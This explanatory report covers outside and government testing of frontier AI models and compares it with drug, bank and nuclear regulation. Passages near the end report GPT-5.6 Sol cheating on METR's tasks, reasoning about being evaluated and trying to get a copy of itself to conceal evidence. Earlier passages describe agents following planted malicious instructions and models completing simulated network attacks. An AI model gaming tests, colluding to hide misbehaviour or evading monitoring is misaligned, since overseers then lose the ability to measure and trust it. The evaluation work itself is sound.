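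Limited access can still produce useful evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that evaluation findings can be very meaningful, and that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a longer-term goal. Stosz called evaluations some of the best evidence the industry has about safety, but said it was hard to know whether they were sufficient. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. By then Transluce should have published its list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can judge whether the second contract is better than the first.

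## Government testing of frontier AI

Private evaluators have to accept whatever terms a developer offers. Governments have more bargaining power, and several now employ their own testers. The two best-known government testing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department. Their staff are public employees, so no developer can dismiss them or cut their pay. But neither body can make a developer hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office can, though it has much less testing experience.

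### AISI and CAISSI compared

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute at the same time. AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute, dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, and it had become CAISSI by October 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

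| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISSI | Less than a third as many as AISI |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
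| Published results | Regular reports on its tests | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Published comparisons of the CAISSI and AISI budgets differ mainly because only one counts a loan to CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISSI, but it includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. CAISSI receives the loan over two years, which brings its money for this year to about $15 million. The two outlets roughly agree about AISI's budget, which would be about $80 million by the first ratio and a little under $90 million by the second. The Associated Press' ratio better reflects what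 Congress regularly provides, while Transformer's better reflects what CAISSI can spend now.

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three budget years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even with the loan, CAISI has less than a quarter of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received for research in 2026.

The difference will probably grow. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that Britain's autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million. If the money has to last three years, it adds about $53 million a year. The Budget also put £165 million into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the initiative with up to £200 million in model credits and access, which could exceed the government's own spending on it. This will let the initiative's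 scientists run many more experiments, but they will depend on two companies whose models they may need to criticise.

### Recruiting testers

Neither the UK nor the US government can match the salaries above $300,000 that leading developers often advertise. In 2025 the UK's AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and US law caps ordinary federal salaries at just under $200,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants people to come for "tours of duty" and then leave.

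Both institutes have nevertheless hired well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing some of the best technical people into government. Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. A government tester may see several companies' models in a year, an attraction no developer can offer because its researchers can't normally test rivals' unreleased models.

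Short appointments would keep testers' knowledge current, since developers' methods change quickly. But a tester who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Frequent departures also deprive the regulator of experience. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear officials often changed jobs before they had learned much about reactors. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping a permanent core of staff and restricting which companies' models temporary recruits may test.

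### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's cyber ranges are among its most informative tests. They are simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The agent starts with access to one part of the network. It might find a password on the first computer, use it to log in to a second, exploit a flaw there to reach a third, and so on until it controls the network. The attack in one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

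A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than a single task. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and cannot recover from a failure, has only a 19 percent chance of completing 32 steps. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 72 percent. A small improvement on short hacking puzzles can therefore greatly increase what an attacker could achieve, and a tester who used only short puzzles might miss that increase.

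In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it had tested to complete The Last Ones, an attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, which could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but the three successes show that the model can complete the attack.

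It was less clear what this meant for real companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its test ranges have no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could exploit systems with weak security. It urged organisations to install security updates, restrict who can use their systems and keep thorough logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

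OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that hacking ability was improving in more than one family of models. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos could not have shown this. Comparing different companies' models on the same test is one of the most useful things a government tester can do.

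The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The recent gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about four months for general ability, but AISI measured hacking, a specific danger that a government might need to plan for. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will catch up with the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

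### Five months to build a test, five hours to solve it

AISI's staff then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with valuable commercial research. On 1 December 2026 they announced that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, and that AISI wrote that the range "was solved the first time we used it". AISI had expected its ranges to remain unsolved for much longer. Turkey's public broadcaster, TRT Haber, reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the successful attempt used about $50 worth of computing.

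Once a model completes a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. Nuclear laboratories can use a good experiment for decades because the physics of boiling water does not change, but AISI has to keep paying skilled people to build new ranges and may get only one round of results from each.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had done original security research that it had not seen before and could probably do more. That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, but they might do worse against a real company, since Zero Energy also had no human defenders. AISI had also removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter protections.

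AISI shared the findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he gave a speech on 30 November calling the moment a "tipping point". The same day, AISI published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations that any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to disconnect every system that did not need the internet.

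By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks. AISI's findings can prompt a developer to fix a weakness or help possible victims prepare, but they cannot keep a model off the market. Preparing is still useful, particularly if other developers will soon sell models with similar abilities.

### Seventeen days without assured access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and say its access depends on the developers' goodwill. That access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models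 with allies. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

AISI kept access to some models. It had already tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing the industry's main advances. But Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations.

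Access returned 17 days after the request became public. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the restored access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Parliament could make AISI's access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would protect AISI against a developer that preferred not to be tested, but it would not help with a model that the developer sells only in the United States or one that the American government forbids it to export. Developers and the United States have no duty to keep the arrangement going, but both have a reason to, because AISI gives developers free expert testing and gives the United States findings that its own smaller unit might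 miss.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI's agreements with developers date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed too, so the agreements covered five of the leading American developers, at least formally.

In 2025, CAISI staff discovered two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the systems it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also compared American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents running the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

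In 2026 CAISSI lost two leaders and most of its public voice:

- In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of that company.
- In May the Commerce Department took the description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.
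- In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking why in August.
- Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months. The head of the standards institute now also serves as CAISSI's acting director.
- In October The Information reported that the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to CNA. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

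In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

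Before the move, CAISSI lacked influence. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the technical evaluations seem to have had little influence on it.

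Moving experts closer to decision-makers can be sensible. When France did this with its nuclear safety institute, it kept a duty to publish, whereas CAISSI has moved closer to the White House while publishing less. Outsiders could read Tristan Massie's objections to aducanumab, but they would probably never find out if the White House overruled a CAISSI tester.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how good CAISSI's current work is. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have found fewer because it has less money and fewer people. It may also have reported flaws privately, or found some that the government considers too sensitive to disclose.

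### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the intelligence agencies the lead role in testing models for hacking ability. It required a small group of national security officials to create a classified test, and required agencies to write a framework for early access to models. The framework followed in August.

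Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The order calls these models "covered frontier models". The government then asks a participating developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners". Those partners, which include companies running critical infrastructure, get the model before everyone else so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems.

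Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the minimum of 20 that the private evaluators' standard often calls for. SecureBio had four working days with Astra. The NSA also has expert hackers, secure computers and secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks, none of which a nonprofit could easily obtain.

Developers do not have to take part. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. But the administration has already used export controls against Anthropic, and other developers will remember this when deciding whether to cooperate. Their cooperation may therefore be less voluntary than the order suggests, although nobody has written down what would happen if they refused. A House bill introduced in November would make NSA review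 compulsory.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The think tank wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have government contracts and secure buildings. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The think tank also wants the government to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

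Other regulators also combine the two jobs. The FDA, for example, decides what evidence a drug needs and whether a company has supplied it, but it publishes its rules and reviews, and its advisers usually debate in public. The NSA has a good reason to keep its questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. Even so, it could publish how many models it tested, what kinds of task it used and how often a second team reached the same result. Security-cleared assessors from a research centre would add a useful check, although the public would still have to take their word for it.

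The test covers only hacking, so passing it would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its users.

### What the national laboratories do for AI

The government knows more about nuclear weapons than AI developers do. Much of the relevant information is secret by law, so scientists at the national laboratories can check whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, but an ordinary employee of an AI company cannot.

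In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's experts tested whether Claude models could give someone dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency, the company and national laboratories then built a classifier, a program that sorts users' conversations into harmful and harmless. The aim is to refuse someone asking how to build a bomb while still answering a student who asks how a reactor works. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the classifier had sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests and that the company had started using it on Claude.

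The experts could draw up a list of warning signs without telling the company the secrets behind it. This approach would also suit other dangers about which the government has knowledge that companies lack. It would be less useful for studying whether a model deceives people, because the laboratories have no secret knowledge about that.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has also built a test platform called Mjölnir with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. Electricity companies, grid operators, software suppliers and other users upload a model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or extract information from it. They can run the same attacks on several models to compare them, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A power company could use this to choose the safest of three models for predicting demand,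 for example. But users can upload only models whose files they have, which rules out most closed frontier models unless the developer takes part.

The laboratories' reactor work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more lasting, because the commission pays for it every year and can require reactor operators to supply the data it needs. No American AI regulator can similarly order an experiment on a developer's model. A developer can stop cooperating with tests for nuclear misuse, and Mjölnir serves buyers in the energy industry.

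The Energy Department is also a customer and partner of the AI companies. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists from several laboratories could use it. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its research has a conflict of interest, though a milder one than the laboratories already face on nuclear power, where their main customer wants more reactors.

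### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require developers of general-purpose AI models to provide information. Its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against them took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers about the safety and security of their models, independent outside evaluations, and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

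If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can request access to the model, including the source code, through an online connection or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market.

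These powers are much stronger than AISI's or CAISI's, but using them requires people who can test a frontier model. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and some worked on promoting AI, so only some could run a difficult evaluation.

The office has therefore hired contractors. For hacking risks, it chose a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Capgemini will model the threats, develop tests and carry out assessments at the office's request. The Commission chooses and pays the contractors, the arrangement that worked best in the research on auditors. But Capgemini also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so the Commission needs to know which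 developers Capgemini works with, just as outsiders need to know about Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

The office can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who are not allowed to work for the developers they advise on. The panel can send the office a formal alert that a model poses a serious risk, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. In this respect the panel has a larger role than an FDA advisory committee, which usually waits for the agency to call a meeting. But the panel is very new. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, was the first that members could attend in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

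The Commission is still working out how outside testing should operate. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators need, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In November it asked experts, in its *Call for participants*, for advice on evaluators who work inside a developer. Asking first is sensible because no established standard exists for this. But until the AI Office has evaluated a frontier model itself, nobody can tell whether it would notice something a developer had missed or hidden.

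### China's tests before release

China requires tests before a company can offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model with questions and can delay the registration if they dislike the answers.

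A national standard sets out how providers should test a model. A provider has to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which include political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

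This is closer to drug approval than anything in Britain or the United States, because officials can keep a product from the public. But the tests mainly check what a chatbot says, especially about politics. An agent that could break into a company's network might pass all of them, because it can answer questions acceptably without showing whether it can hack. The company offering the chatbot also writes many of the questions and runs most of the tests, and the regulator does not publish assessments that outside scientists could check.

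## Why these supports are thin for frontier AI

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market and still learn little about whether the model behind it can hack. Legal power over a product does not automatically produce people who understand it, so weak laws cannot be the only reason independent expertise on AI is scarce. Other proposed reasons are the technology's origins in private companies, the lack of proven tests, the speed of new releases and developers' need to protect secrets. Each reason should also fit drugs, banks and reactors, even if it sounds convincing for AI alone. If secrecy kept experts out of AI companies, for example, it should keep them out of banks too.

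### Legal duty

A company has little reason to pay for a test that might stop it from selling its product. If the law creates the demand for outside testing, such testing should be rare before the law requires it and common afterwards.

American drug regulation fits this fairly well. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces how it developed. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, but not block new ones. In the 1930s, after a crisis over unsafe drugs, Congress added review before sale, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The contract laboratories and trial organisations that companies now hire developed largely to satisfy such rules.

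The duty itself seems to matter less than what a company loses by ignoring it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. They had tested the same drugs much more diligently before approval, which they needed in order to sell them. The AI Now Institute likewise traces the FDA's strength to its control over market entry, and calls the equivalent controls on AI in the United States haphazard. For example, a cloud service that holds federal data needs a security certificate, but the rest of the industry has no such requirement.

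Finance fits less neatly, because many large American companies hired auditors before Congress required audits in the 1930s. Lenders and investors wanted the audits, and investors also bought bond ratings though no law required it. Business customers could put similar pressure on AI developers, and some already ask about privacy and reliability. But they would have little reason to pay to find out whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers.

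A legal duty also doesn't guarantee honest work. The law required the pollution audits in Gujarat and the audit of Enron, and Industrial Bio-Test sold many of its studies to companies that needed them for regulators. A law could create a market for AI evaluation within a year or two, faster than governments could remedy most of the other causes. But the quality of the evaluations would depend on who chose the evaluators and what the evaluators could see.

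### Where the knowledge began

The US government had laboratories with many reactor scientists before companies wanted to sell nuclear electricity. In frontier AI, the expertise developed first in companies, which trained the largest models, and governments hired their first dedicated testers in 2023. Government scientists have the advantage only in testing models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, because the state developed that knowledge first.

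Drugs and banks don't follow this pattern. Companies developed most modern medicines, and bankers were lending money long before anyone supervised them, yet both industries now face thousands of public experts. Governments hired those experts once they had decisions to make. Stein and colleagues mention a concentration of skills in particular government departments as only one of many historical influences on who audits an industry. They also suggest that public bodies can build expertise when the public is worried enough about a danger, and they rate concern about AI as high. (They measured concern by counting news search results, which is a crude method.)

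Drug regulators had help from science outside the companies. Carpenter and Ezell credit the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, with shaping how the FDA thinks about testing drugs in phases. AI has plenty of independent scientists too, but most lack the computing power and access to study the leading models. Who owns the equipment and employs the specialists now therefore matters more than where frontier AI began. A government can change that by buying equipment and hiring specialists, as Britain has partly done with AISI.

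### A drug trial that any statistician can check

Money is of limited use if the testers don't know what to measure. Drug trials show what a mature method looks like. Suppose that 15 percent of patients with a certain heart condition go to hospital within a year, and Halvorsen, the made-up drug company, hopes that its pill will cut this to 10 percent. Its statistician wants only a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference, in either direction, if the pill does nothing. She also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

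n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686

The 0.125 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.05 is the difference between them. The 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent that the statistician chose.

You can check the figure of 686 patients per group by counting expected hospitalizations. About 103 people on the placebo and about 69 on the pill would be expected to go to hospital, a difference of 34. This difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12, so it must be at least 24 (1.96 standard deviations) for the trial to succeed. The expected difference is 10 above that threshold, and a trial of this size will succeed four times in five. Halvorsen's statistician and the FDA's would agree on this before the first patient enrolled. A common shortcut gives 683 per group,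 which is almost the same.

An AI evaluator can use the same formula. She could give an old model and a new one 686 attempts each at breaking into a simulated network, and detect a fall in the success rate from 15 to 10 percent. This would probably cost much less than the drug trial. But the drug trial measures hospital admissions, which patients care about, whereas nobody knows how many real break-ins a lower success rate in the simulation would prevent.

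Detecting a change in the rate of a rarer event takes a much larger sample. Halvorsen would need about 7,750 patients in each group to detect a fall in the event rate from 1.5 to 1 percent. There are no cases to count of someone starting an epidemic with a model's help.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates the time horizon by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

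When METR (2026) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed details of the hidden tests. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

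| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure would make GPT-5.6 Sol about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and METR already had few of those. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

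Each way of scoring can be defended. Cheating should count as failure if the aim is to learn whether a model can do honest engineering, but someone worried about hacking might think that finding the hidden answer showed considerable skill. Drug statisticians face similar choices, such as how to count patients who drop out, but those choices seldom change the result 24-fold, and the rules are settled before the trial.

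METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this partly on the long-term trend in AI ability and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. That conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely on the developer's own figures because its main test had not produced a usable result.

The method has worked better on other models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide by the standards of a drug trial, but narrow enough to show roughly how much the model could do unaided.

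### The missing link between scores and harm

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results are less accurate for a complete product or a group of agents than for a single model, because more things can vary.

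Nuclear engineers also have very few accidents to count, but they can break an accident into steps, such as the heating of the fuel tubes, and test many of them separately. Whether a model that does well on a virology quiz could help someone cause an epidemic depends on the attacker's patience and laboratory skill, the materials he can buy and the chance that the police stop him, none of which the quiz measures. Researchers can study some of the steps in such an attack, for example by comparing how well novices carry out harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. But these experiments are slow, and a result for one model may not apply to the next.

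Drug reviewers also have a good idea of what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors have known about for decades and can detect with standard tests. Doctors can also estimate how often a drug causes it. With AI, people may not be able to list the dangers, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Deliberately attacking a model to find weaknesses helps, but Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The designers of those tests did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

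AI tests can also stop being useful, as AISI's hardest simulated network did on its first use, and leaked questions can end up in training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on a combined index of benchmarks. When it revised the index in September, it withheld more material to make cheating harder and corrected errors in one test's answer keys. Secret questions stay useful longer, but other scientists can't check them for mistakes.

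One problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about how it was being evaluated. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

This makes good results harder to interpret than they are for a new drug, where fewer patients with side effects is good news. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR about it. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide it. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that no ordinary pre-release test could show whether a model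 had improved or had just become better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The lack of a good method best explains why AI evaluations are weak, but it explains less well why there are so few evaluators. Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs about a decade before the first modern randomised drug trials, and the Atomic Energy Commission licensed large reactors before anyone could reliably predict how their emergency cooling would behave. Regulators in both industries needed answers, and they paid or compelled others to develop better methods. Governments can fund that research for AI, but they cannot dictate when it will succeed.

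### How fast models change

GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts even a tiny increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of the changes may be noise. Part of the rapid turnover comes from companies updating their own models. OpenAI released five newer versions of GPT-5 in less than nine months, according to the release dates in Epoch's data.

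Drug and reactor reviews take far longer. The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the filing date, which is 60 days after the application arrives. For urgent drugs, the goal is six months. The FDA has been meeting these goals, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. In the first round of review, it approved 68 percent of the standard applications filed in the 2024 budget year.

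The NRC (2025) aims to decide on new reactor designs within 18 months. TerraPower, a reactor developer, applied in March 2024 for permission to build a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The agency first planned a 27-month review but finished in 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The NRC (2026) authorised the permit in March 2026, but the company still needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

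| Review | Approximate total time | Seven-week periods in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent new drug | 8 months | 5 |
| Standard new drug | 12 months | 7 |
| NRC target for a new reactor | 18 months | 11 |
| Kemmerer, from application to permit | 24 months | 15 |

If a regulator took as long to review an AI model as the FDA takes to review an ordinary drug, several better models would usually be released before it finished. But the comparison is slightly unfair. AI companies release models this quickly partly because nobody makes them wait, and a drug company might also sell a new version of its product every few weeks if the law allowed it.

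Experts can keep up with something that changes constantly, as bank supervisors do. A large bank makes new loans and trades every day, so supervisors keep a permanent team on it instead of starting a new review each time. Evaluators can also concentrate on what is new. METR had found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, so when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the model was such an improvement and concluded that it was. This approach saves a lot of time, as long as the evaluator can tell a small change from a large one.

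Building a new test usually takes longer than running it. A good one can take five months to build, and the leading model might change three times in that period. The evaluators' own standard recommends 20 working days for running tests, which fits comfortably into seven weeks if the developer provides the model early enough. A law could give evaluators more time with each model, but only better methods and more staff would help them build tests faster.

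### Secrets and stolen weights

Developers have good reasons to guard their weights, which a thief could carry away on a portable hard drive. Drug companies, by contrast, have to disclose a new molecule to patent it, and the patent stops competitors from selling it. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but someone could steal and misuse an AI model that its developer had decided not to release.

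Even so, other regulators handle very sensitive material, including banks' loan files, drug companies' manufacturing secrets and patients' medical records. Carpenter and Ezell note that American supervisors collect hundreds, perhaps thousands, of figures from each bank every quarter, sometimes including its spending on lawyers and consultants.

Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine auditing regimes found more public auditing in industries with more sensitive information, perhaps because public bodies already have security clearances and legal powers to demand documents. Nine cases cannot prove much, but they do not support the idea that companies must keep sensitive information from outside experts.

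Secrecy helps explain why outsiders accept such poor terms. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this approval as a check for confidential details, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

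The law requires bank examiners to keep a bank's secrets but gives the bank no veto over their conclusions. A government could write a similar rule for AI evaluators, with criminal penalties for leaks. It would also need secure rooms and computers, which would cost money but require no scientific breakthrough. In most cases, the evaluators could work on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the weights.

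### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

The obvious way to create demand for outside expertise would be to copy the FDA. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering a process in which companies would release new models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Trump called off the order's signing ceremony at a few hours' notice, saying he disliked parts of the order. The order he signed in June made testing voluntary.

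Carpenter and Ezell had already explained why such a system would be difficult. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. They argue that this works for drugs because of several conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet:

- The regulator can identify the product. A molecule stays the same, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new model.
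- The danger comes mainly after approval. Developers can suffer a theft, or lose control of a model, before they ask to release it.
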